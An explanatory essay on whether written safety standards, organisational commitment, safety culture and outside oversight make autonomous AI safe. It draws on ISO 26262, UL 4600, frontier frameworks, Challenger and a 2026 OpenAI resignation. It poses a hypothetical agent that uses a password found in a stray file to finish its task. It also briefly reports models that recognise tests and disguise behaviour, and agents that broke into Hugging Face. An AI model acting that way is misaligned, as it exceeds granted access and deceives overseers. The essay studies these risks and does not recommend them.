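# Are safety standards enough for autonomous AI? What organisational commitment, safety culture and outside oversight add

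## What safety standards, organisational commitment and safety culture are

An autonomous AI system takes actions in the world without a person approving each one. Driverless cars do this on public roads, and software agents do it inside computer systems. Written safety standards now cover a growing share of both. A safety standard is an agreed, checkable set of requirements for making or running something safely. Nuclear power, aviation and the car industry worked under such standards long before AI, and their accident investigators learned to examine the organisations as well as their documents. That experience led to the ideas of organisational commitment and safety culture. Organisational commitment is the money, staff, time and authority to stop work that leaders give to safety, as opposed to what they say about it. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much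 weight safety gets in an organisation's everyday choices.

### Why autonomy is hard to write rules for

In a driverless car, software builds a model of the surroundings from camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). A second layer of software plans a manoeuvre, the car steers or brakes, and the cycle repeats. Much of this software is built with machine learning, so its behaviour comes from training examples rather than from rules that an engineer wrote and can read.

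A software agent is a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a company's databases. Agents can work for hours at a stretch, writing and debugging code, managing email and buying goods, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026). The person who set the task may see only the result.

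Safety engineers have traditionally listed what could go wrong, traced each hazard to its causes and specified a safeguard for each cause. They cannot complete such a list for a car in open traffic. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a week-long expert seminar whose participants noted that AI components make decisions even in situations nobody foresaw, and called verifying such decisions an unsolved problem. Road testing alone cannot solve it, because serious crashes are so rare per kilometre that demonstrating safety by driving would take billions of test kilometres, a figure that *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats.

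With software agents, the trouble lies as much in the actions as in the surroundings. An employer may reasonably let an agent read confidential files and also let it email people outside the company, yet an agent that does one and then the other has leaked a secret. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that the violations organisations worry about are properties of sequences of actions, while ordinary access controls permit or block a type of action and rarely take account of what came before it. Controls that inspect an agent's request also lack relevant facts, because they receive only the name of the tool and the values the agent supplied. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) observes that other systems hold information such as whether anyone has checked a prescription for drug interactions or whether a licence is valid.

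### Four kinds of safety standard

Technical engineering standards apply most directly to the product. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) developed ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics. Engineers using it rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the event could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements for design and testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) states that the requirements also apply to individual software components, each of which needs its own specification and test evidence.

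Most of the checking can happen inside the company. Colleagues review the documents, auditors (often from the quality department) confirm that staff follow the prescribed processes, and a safety assessor then makes an overall judgement. At level C the assessor must come from a different team, and at level D from a different department or from outside the company, according to *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*, a guide by Kugler Maag Cie, a consultancy that carries out such assessments. The assessor needs no particular certificate. The guide describes a favourable report as a recommendation that the company accept the product as functionally safe, not as a safety certificate. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, advises in *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020) that full compliance is the minimum for keeping up with the state of the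 art but is not in general enough to make a product safe.

One reason is the scope of ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning electronics and expressly excludes their "nominal performance", meaning how well they do the job when nothing has broken. It therefore does not cover a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow while its camera and computer work exactly as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses that kind of failure, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components. The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, is still current. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of part 8 of its successor on 14 October 2026, and the draft keeps the exclusion.

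Other standards call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, which covers autonomous products, sets out what a credible argument must address without prescribing any technology. Its lists of topics are deliberately open, so the design team must add whatever its own vehicle and operating conditions call for. This addresses the problem that a complete list would be endless, but the result then depends on the team's diligence and imagination. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for cars with higher levels of automation, and treats UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as filling that gap.

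The American standards body Underwriters Laboratories publishes UL 4600. Its voting committee has included vehicle developers, suppliers, consumer advocates, academics and government officials, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the text. According to the guide, experts within the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case, and an independent assessor, who may be an employee, mainly audits whether it is complete and traceable. The resulting report states how far the company has met the standard's requirements but need not reveal the safety case, so outsiders can learn that it passed without being able to read it. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety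 case. This third edition, which extended the standard to driverless trucks according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), was still the latest in mid-2026. Companies follow the standard voluntarily, but the proposed SELF DRIVE Act in the United States would require makers of automated vehicles to prepare a safety case and show it to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

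A management-system standard sets out how an organisation must manage risk, not how safe its product must be. OHSAS 18001, for workplace safety, is an older example with a longer record. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, covers AI. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself and correct any problems the audits find. Certification bodies, which are auditing firms hired by the applicant, examine records and interview staff before issuing a certificate. The certificate confirms that the management system meets the standard's requirements, but it does not certify any particular AI product. In 2026, organisations still certify against the first edition of the standard.

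Companies that train advanced AI models have also written rules for themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. In these published documents, a developer states which model capabilities it tests for and what it must do when they appear. The first came out in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High", for example by giving a novice meaningful help towards a known biological weapon, needs strong safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

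METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The usual thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only three frameworks, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list loss of control or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) among their main risks, which is weak coverage for autonomous systems. All twelve address accountability, but METR describes much of this as intentions to set up internal and external oversight. When a model passes, the company has therefore judged, under rules it wrote and may revise, that the model is below the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough. In 2026 the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary everywhere, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish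 and comply with one.

Of these four examples, only ISO/IEC 42001 normally leads to certification by an outside firm, but it also involves the least examination of the product. When a standard deals more directly with how the car or model will behave, the company can do most of the assessment itself.

Standards for software agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls agent risk management a nascent field. It finds that developers and governments are converging on similar controls, but that governance lags behind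 companies, which grant agents more autonomy as the agents perform better.

### Safety culture and the terms around it

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the accident at Chernobyl, a power station in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded during a test in April 1986. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the phrase in its report on the accident later that year, but nobody defined it exactly until the group did so in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes the safety of a nuclear plant an "overriding priority" and gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". It added that good practices "are not sufficient if applied mechanically". The group expected managers to reply that they did all this already, so it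 attached a long series of questions about visible signs of safety culture and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

The term "safety culture" came from the Chernobyl accident, which was in part a failure to write rules down. The operators put the reactor into a condition that virtually guaranteed an accident. But a later review, which the consultancy Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* summarises, found that they had not broken vital operating policies in doing so, because nobody had articulated any. Nor had anyone told the operating organisation how much safety depended on keeping a minimum operating reactivity margin, roughly the amount of control-rod capacity in use in the core.

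A later definition, also from the nuclear industry, is now at least as common. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) quotes it. It describes safety culture as the product of individual and group values, attitudes and perceptions, together with people's "competencies, and patterns of behavior", which determine how committed an organisation is to managing health and safety and how well it does so. Under the 1991 definition, an organisation has a safety culture only if it already puts safety first, so the claim that safety culture makes organisations safer is close to true by definition. The later definition describes something every organisation has, in a better or worse form, so researchers can test whether the better form goes with fewer accidents. No single definition has become standard, and *What is safety culture?*, a page by the British rail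 safety body RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here".

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is staff's current perception of how much safety matters to their managers, and researchers measure it by survey. The aviation paper compares climate to a mood and culture to a personality, because culture lasts longer and is harder to change. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses a 48-item questionnaire. It follows this with confidential workshops because some staff remain guarded even in an anonymous survey, and a neutral answer can mean several things.

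Unlike safety standards and safety culture, organisational commitment is largely a matter of record. The IAEA group listed things an outsider could verify: enough experienced staff to work "without undue haste or pressure", adequate funds, an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and a stated policy that safety overrides production schedules if necessary. Commitment can also change faster than culture. A new chief executive could double the safety budget in a week, but staff who had seen colleagues suffer for raising problems would probably stay quiet for much longer.

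A just culture treats honest mistakes as information and punishes only recklessness or intentional wrongdoing, so that people report problems instead of staying silent. An engineer who misconfigures a test can say so without fear, but one who switches off a monitor to meet a deadline cannot expect the same protection. Many of the resulting reports describe near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than accidents, and organisations can learn from them without the harm an accident causes.

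Safety standards and safety culture overlap, because a standard can include requirements about culture. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Affirmative safety* that AI developers offer evidence of their safety culture as part of a safety case.

### The question and three answers

Symbolic compliance and selection effects make it harder to judge what standards achieve. Symbolic compliance is when an organisation meets a standard's formal requirements without changing its daily practice. A selection effect arises if safer companies are more likely to adopt a standard, since adopters may then have fewer accidents even if the standard changed nothing. The disagreement is also partly about outside oversight, which means checking or enforcement by a body the company does not control, such as a regulator, court, inspector or independent evaluator.

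There are three views on whether safety standards alone can make autonomous AI safe. The first is that well-made standards can provide most of the safety needed, because they can specify the product, the process and much of the management behaviour that safety requires. The second is that standards depend on organisational commitment and safety culture, because people who do not care what a rule is for will apply it badly in situations its writers never imagined. The third is that standards work only when someone outside the company enforces them, because commercial pressure will eventually weaken both the written rules and the good intentions of the people who wrote them.

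## The case that well-made standards do most of the work

Few people who favour standards think that standards alone can make an autonomous system safe. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) made an early and detailed case for governing AI through international standards, but wrote that they "will not be a complete solution". He compared them to ISO 14001, a management-system standard for environmental protection. Companies worldwide held more than 360,000 ISO 14001 certificates in 2017, and certifying a single site could cost more than $100,000, yet the larger environmental problems remained.

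Standards bodies also make modest claims for their standards. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists benefits such as traceability, cost savings and demonstrating responsible use of AI, but not fewer accidents. According to SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian standards body's entry for the European edition, the aim is for organisations to run AI systems in line with stakeholders' requirements and applicable regulations.

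Supporters of this view think that writing good standards and getting companies to follow them does more to make autonomous AI safer than anything else a society can do deliberately. A legislature can require engineers to test for a hazard, but it cannot order them to care about it.

### Lessons from accidents and rules written before one

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who worked with Underwriters Laboratories on UL 4600, describes the standard in The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* as a set of requirements and "safety lessons learned". Suppose one developer finds that its cars misread a certain kind of roadworks. If the committee adds the topic to the standard, every later developer has to address it, including teams that never heard of the original failure. If nobody writes the lesson down, only the people who learned it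 can use it. The Chernobyl operators could not act on a lesson that nobody had given them, however conscientious they were.

This argument is weaker for advanced AI models, because the accidents that worry people most have not happened. If-then commitments are meant to address this. They take the form "if a model can do X, we must have protection Y in place first", and they make up most of the frontier safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), where the trigger is a model's ability to guide a malicious person without relevant expertise towards a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggests a success rate above 10% as the threshold.

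If a model has that ability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably stops even determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. Nobody can test the ability directly without making weapons, so evaluators use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. The developer can leave a margin by acting when results suggest a model is getting close to having the ability.

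People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on the rule. Someone who expects the dangerous ability to appear next year gets protections soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little beyond testing. Roughly this happened in 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies might have added the safeguards without any written commitment. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to the same report, so a developer may not discover that a model has the ability that triggers the rule.

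*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a commitment written in 2020 would probably have called for a pause once models showed apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and that models have since done this or come close. The essay argues for pausing now, but it also supports writing thresholds down early. Nobody had made that commitment in 2020, so no company broke its word by not pausing.

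Karnofsky does not think voluntary commitments will hold when they conflict with large commercial opportunities. He expected companies to try them out first, formal standards and outside audits to follow within a year or two, and regulators to adopt what had proved practical. By February 2026 that process had started but not got far. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary.

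### Checking, continuity and commercial pressure

Outsiders can check a written requirement more easily than a culture. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight AI developers against governance measures in the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and lists published frameworks for five of them. Anyone with the documents could repeat the comparison. Studying a culture requires access to staff and enough trust that they will speak frankly. However, comparing documents does not show whether companies do what they have promised.

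Standards can also outlast the people who adopted them. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 runs in a three-year cycle of initial audit, surveillance and recertification, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO 42001 requirements* says management must stay actively involved throughout. A new chief executive who lost interest would risk failing an audit or losing the certificate, and customers might notice. This does not apply to frontier safety frameworks, because new leaders can rewrite the company's own rules.

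Courts, insurers and buyers also give firms reasons to adopt standards. Four research and policy institutes, FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI, told NIST that firms adopt standards to meet customer demand, help their reputation and gain some protection from liability. In American defence purchasing, according to Cihon, a project manager cites a standard in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and later uses it to judge whether the contractor has delivered. A court would find it much harder to judge whether a contractor had met a clause requiring a good safety culture.

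These pressures weaken as AI work gets further from a product for sale. Cihon thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to emerge unless the research community deliberately worked to create one, because no customer would ask for it. The same problem applies to an agent that a developer uses only for its own research.

### Writing commitment and culture into a standard

If a standard can require leaders to fund safety work and protect people who report problems, then standards can cover commitment and culture too, and much of the disagreement with the second view would disappear. Cihon suggests four ways standards could spread a culture of safety. They set expectations, remind a company that outsiders have a stake in its procedures, and make staff repeat safe practices until these become routine. They can also be built into tools, for example as a checklist that a researcher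 must complete before the software will train a model. He draws these mechanisms from sociological theory and does not measure any of them.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on leadership, which two compliance firms paraphrase similarly in Cyberday's *Leadership and commitment* and ISMS.online's *Understanding Leadership of ISO 42001 Requirement 5*. Top management must align the AI policy with the organisation's strategy, build the standard's requirements into business processes, provide the necessary resources and promote a culture of continual improvement. As evidence, an auditor could accept a signed policy, a budget, a list of who holds which responsibility, and records of the management reviews that the standard also requires. The auditor could also interview staff to find out whether they know about these measures.

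However, the definition of top management leaves a gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical edition of the standard, lets an organisation apply the system to only part of itself, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. An auditor could therefore find ample commitment from a division head whose superiors would overrule them as soon as a product was late.

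UL 4600 addresses culture through the safety case. In Ansys' *UL4600 making the case*, Koopman says that to earn trust, developers must explain a combination of things that includes a strong safety culture, rigorous engineering and feedback from vehicles in use. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (2026) proposes building a just culture by using the standard together with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in a safety case still hold. A company could, for instance, track how many hazards its engineers report and how long each one stays open.

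An assessor could check such figures but would have no fixed level to compare them with, because UL 4600, according to Underwriters Laboratories, sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. The benefit predicted in the 2026 paper also comes when companies apply the standard "beyond compliance". This is a significant concession, because going beyond compliance is the decisive step and it depends on the company's own motivation.

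The most detailed requirements are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI). Developers sign the code voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Enforcement of the Act was due to begin in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

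Measure 8.1 of the code covers responsibilities. To be presumed compliant, a large developer must, among other things, give a board committee or independent body oversight of risk management. It must also appoint an executive to monitor the process, and that executive must not run research or product development. Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee how staff, money, information and computing power are allocated to the people responsible for risk. Organisation charts, budgets and computing logs would be good evidence that a developer has met these requirements. The list in Measure 8.2 omits time, which safety staff often lack before a release.

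Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's text gives seven examples of indicators, and for each of them an auditor could ask for something specific:

| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Evidence an auditor could accept |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Dated messages, and interviews about what staff remember of them |
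| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Minutes that record objections and the replies |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Pay and promotion criteria, and the reporting lines of risk assessors |
| Anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns and familiar with the channels and the framework | The questionnaire, response rate and results by team |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | A log of reports with dates and outcomes |
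| The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year | The policy and dated notices |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Later personnel records of those who did, and any complaints or lawsuits |

The annual notice is the easiest of these to verify and probably the least informative. Survey results and report logs are better evidence because they depend on what staff do, not only on what managers write. But few reports in a year could mean that little went wrong or that people were afraid to speak. Retaliation is even harder to verify, because an auditor may find a case but can seldom establish that there were none.

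The seven indicators are examples, so a signatory does not have to satisfy them all. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions and risk-management measures, which include governance measures under the code's glossary. However, they need to produce these records only when the EU's AI Office asks. A company can also easily copy the language. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, already has a heading on promoting a healthy risk culture.

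The fifth argument is therefore stronger for commitment than for culture. An auditor can check fairly directly whether a company has paid for a safety team and given its head an independent post. The evidence for culture is indirect, and a company might keep the records a clause requires without its staff adopting the habits the clause is meant to encourage. Only measured results, such as accident rates before and after companies adopt the clause, could show how often that happens.

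### Slow revision and industry influence

A common objection is that standards lag behind the technology. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, before companies sold agents built on large language models. Existing standards may also leave out subjects that matter for advanced AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that international work has concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns, and that people who call for frontier safety standards often don't make clear what kind they mean.

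Defenders reply that a standard can set goals and leave the methods open. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says UL 4600 will not lock in outdated technology because it covers the quality of the safety case. The EU code refers to the "state of the art", which changes as research advances. It also generally requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

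Committees can also work faster than their reputation suggests. The second edition of UL 4600 came out just under two years after the first, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. The current procedures of its publisher, ULSE (2025), allow a provisional standard when it may help protect life, no alternative method is available, and an emergency or other special circumstance calls for prompt action. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, wants developers to release early versions of their risk management and improve them, as they do with their products.

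These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the argument about checking. An auditor can easily confirm that a company ran a named test, but whether its methods are state of the art is a matter of judgement, and two auditors may well disagree. A more flexible standard will stay current for longer but be harder to enforce. Rapid revision isn't guaranteed either, since the third edition of UL 4600 was still the latest about three years after it appeared.

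Another worry is that the firms that must follow a standard will dominate the committee that writes it. They have the expertise, since industry supplies the technical and contextual knowledge that makes standards effective, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* They can also organise, as Microsoft did when it sought ISO approval for its Open XML document format. Cihon recounts that Microsoft placed its experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO.

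ULSE's voting rules offer some protection. A company normally has one vote, and a consultant who represents a company counts as belonging to that company's interest group. No interest group may hold more than half the seats, and the aim is to keep each to a third. But manufacturers and their suppliers count as separate groups, so together they could form a majority. The rules also do not require every group to be represented, so a committee could have no consumers on it.

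Another solution is to have someone else draft the standards. Three chairs (the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald) and six vice-chairs drafted the EU code's safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

In 2019 Cihon was more concerned that leading AI organisations were staying away from standards committees. Of those he considered, only Google and Microsoft had joined the American committee that feeds into ISO's work on AI, and none had joined the British one. A standards scholar also told him that no academic work focused on corporate lobbying at ISO, the IEC or the engineers' association IEEE. Episodes such as Microsoft's show that a determined company can sway a committee, but they show little about how often this happens or how much it reduces safety.

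## The case that standards depend on commitment and culture

Even a standard that no company had influenced would be applied by people whose employers have products to release. On the second view, a standard is therefore only as good as the organisation applying it. Supporters of this view don't want fewer standards, but they expect the same standard to produce careful work in one company and only paperwork in another.

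The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work into three layers. Engineering teams make a system reliable with technical practices such as benchmark tests and audit trails, which are detailed records, like an aircraft's flight recorder, for reconstructing a failure. Managers create a culture of safety across the organisation. Independent bodies, including regulators, certifiers, auditors and insurers, give outsiders grounds for trust. For the middle layer Shneiderman listed five management practices:

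- Leaders commit themselves to safety.
- Managers invite staff to report problems within the organisation.
- Internal boards review failures and near misses.
- The company reports its failures publicly, so that people discuss them.
- Internal oversight boards examine future plans as well as past practices.

Standards mostly belong to the other two layers. Shneiderman places ISO among the independent bodies and benchmark tests among the engineers' tools. A company could pass the tests and hold the certificates even if its engineers did not report problems they found. Four of the five practices would be easy to write into a standard, and the EU code already does something similar with its reporting channels. The fifth, leadership commitment, is harder to write down, but the other four depend on it. For example, a review board achieves little if executives ignore its findings. Shneiderman lists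 the practices only briefly and gives no evidence that they reduce accidents.

David Manheim, who researches AI risk, argues that if people don't care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, and companies that don't care will avoid regulation or make it useless. His examples are audits at fraudulent companies and carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. If people do care, audits and standards can help them become safer. Manheim therefore treats culture as what makes standards work, not as a replacement for them.

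His examples involve deliberate cheating, for which outside scrutiny may be a better remedy than culture. Volkswagen's cheating came to light after independent researchers measured its cars' exhaust on the road. The argument for culture is more interesting when nobody is cheating, because many accidents happen in organisations whose staff believe they are being careful.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

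In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories. The title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, in which he objected to treating each crash as an isolated event caused by a reckless driver. Kroll and colleagues similarly object to treating the safety of AI as a quality of the model.

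Their argument comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex organisations. Engineers normally check each component against a specification. But an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger may lie in how the components interact. For Kroll and colleagues, the system includes the training data, the model and the monitoring software, as well as the people who approve releases, their incentives and the habits of their workplace. A high score on a safety benchmark describes one component, and they call such results necessary but not enough to establish safety.

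Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that American healthcare organisations used to choose high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but still failed to see that using cost in this way concealed it.

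This example fits poorly with the simplest form of Manheim's claim. The developers cared about the right thing, but that did not help them find the error. An organisation also needs people who know enough to question a choice like that one and have the standing to do so. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers.

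### Four points at which rules need judgement

Suppose an AI developer is testing a software agent a week before its planned release. The company has a good written framework and intends to follow it.

1. **A gap appears.** During a routine test, the agent finds a password in a stray file and uses it to finish its task. The framework lists tests for weapons and cyberattacks but has nothing on this, so the tester must decide whether it counts as a finding at all. Kroll and colleagues note that designers' assumptions can easily cover fewer behaviours than the real system is capable of.
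2. **The news has to travel upward.** The tester tells a team leader, who tells a manager, who tells the executive approving the release. Each of them has some reason to soften the message. Kroll and colleagues count a culture of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster, and say that such preconditions are widespread in information technology.
3. **The schedule forces a trade-off.** A proper investigation would take three weeks. A rule could require an "adequate" investigation, but someone would still have to decide whether one odd result justifies missing the release date.
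4. **Someone decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.** Karnofsky suggested a success rate of 10% for his imagined weapons novice. If a substitute test gives 8%, the model might be below the threshold, or the evaluators might not have tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

The fourth point has a precedent in aviation. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 aircraft. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Shneiderman adds that the designers believed the subsystem could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual.

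Supporters of standards could answer each point with another rule. The framework could require testers to log every unexpected action, let them report directly to the board, set a minimum time for investigations and assign the final decision to someone outside the product team. These good rules would make a company that adopted them less dependent on the character of its managers, but someone would still have to judge what counts as unexpected and when investigators have answered their question.

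How much this matters depends on the technology. Rules could cover nearly everything about a lift, which does the same few things for decades. Autonomous AI changes with every new model and meets situations its makers didn't foresee, so more is left to judgement. The four points do not show how much more, or that good judgement comes from culture rather than, say, training or staff numbers.

### The *Challenger* launch

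The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In the cold that morning, the rubber O-rings in a booster rocket joint failed to seal, and hot gas escaped. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated the effect of cold on the rubber at a televised hearing. But as Kroll and colleagues point out, some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the risk, so it is harder to explain why the organisation missed it.

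In a call on the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), roughly the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was much colder. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints, so the engineers had to argue from incomplete data. NASA had postponed the launch several times, and its managers on the call challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation.

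The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision back several years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but from 1981 onwards inspectors found damaged rings after some flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the remaining margin was acceptable, and the next shuttle returned safely. They came to expect damage, and when somewhat worse damage appeared, they compared it with the last flight rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this process, in which repeated exceptions become the norm, the "normalization of deviance".

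Vaughan also found that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's own rules, which included a formal procedure for accepting known risks. This is good evidence that people can follow demanding rules and still make a disastrous decision, but weaker evidence that the managers didn't care. By Vaughan's account, most of them believed they were working carefully, partly because the procedure gave every exception an analysis and a signature.

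An AI developer could repeat the pattern by releasing a model that had narrowly failed a test, seeing no harm, and treating the test result as the baseline for the next model. The drift might be harder to notice than it was at NASA, because inspectors there could recover the boosters and examine the rings, while a developer may get no comparable sign of how close a release came to causing harm. But *Challenger* is one case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. It shows how an organisation can drift, but not how often such exceptions lead to disaster.

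### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He resigned because he thought the company lacked the care that its technology required.

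爱范儿's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) gives the longest account of Robinson's reasoning. He agrees with colleagues who left before him that AI companies are far from careful enough, but he wants to look beyond particular rules or new laws to the culture beneath them. He thinks Silicon Valley succeeded through extreme self-confidence, and that its culture lacks the humility needed to handle a dangerous technology.

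Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. He pointed to the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to a later failure of the strengthened controls.

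Robinson then builds on a statement by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that rapid progress in AI carried a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If he is right, Robinson argues, a company may not get a chance to learn from its worst mistake. It has to get things nearly right the first time and cannot count on a few heroic people to repair the damage afterwards.

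To keep an ordinary human error from leading to catastrophe, Robinson proposes that AI companies operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Robinson also proposes that researchers develop a new science of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human goals and values, before anyone builds markedly more capable models. According to 爱范儿's account of the essay, the field still has no complete definition of alignment, and models may already be able to recognise a test and disguise how they would otherwise behave.

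He describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but says the company is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it "sprints from one launch to the next". According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he wrote that this pace left little opportunity to consider major changes. His account is close to Vaughan's picture of NASA, and it fits the point about schedules better than the claim that people do not care.

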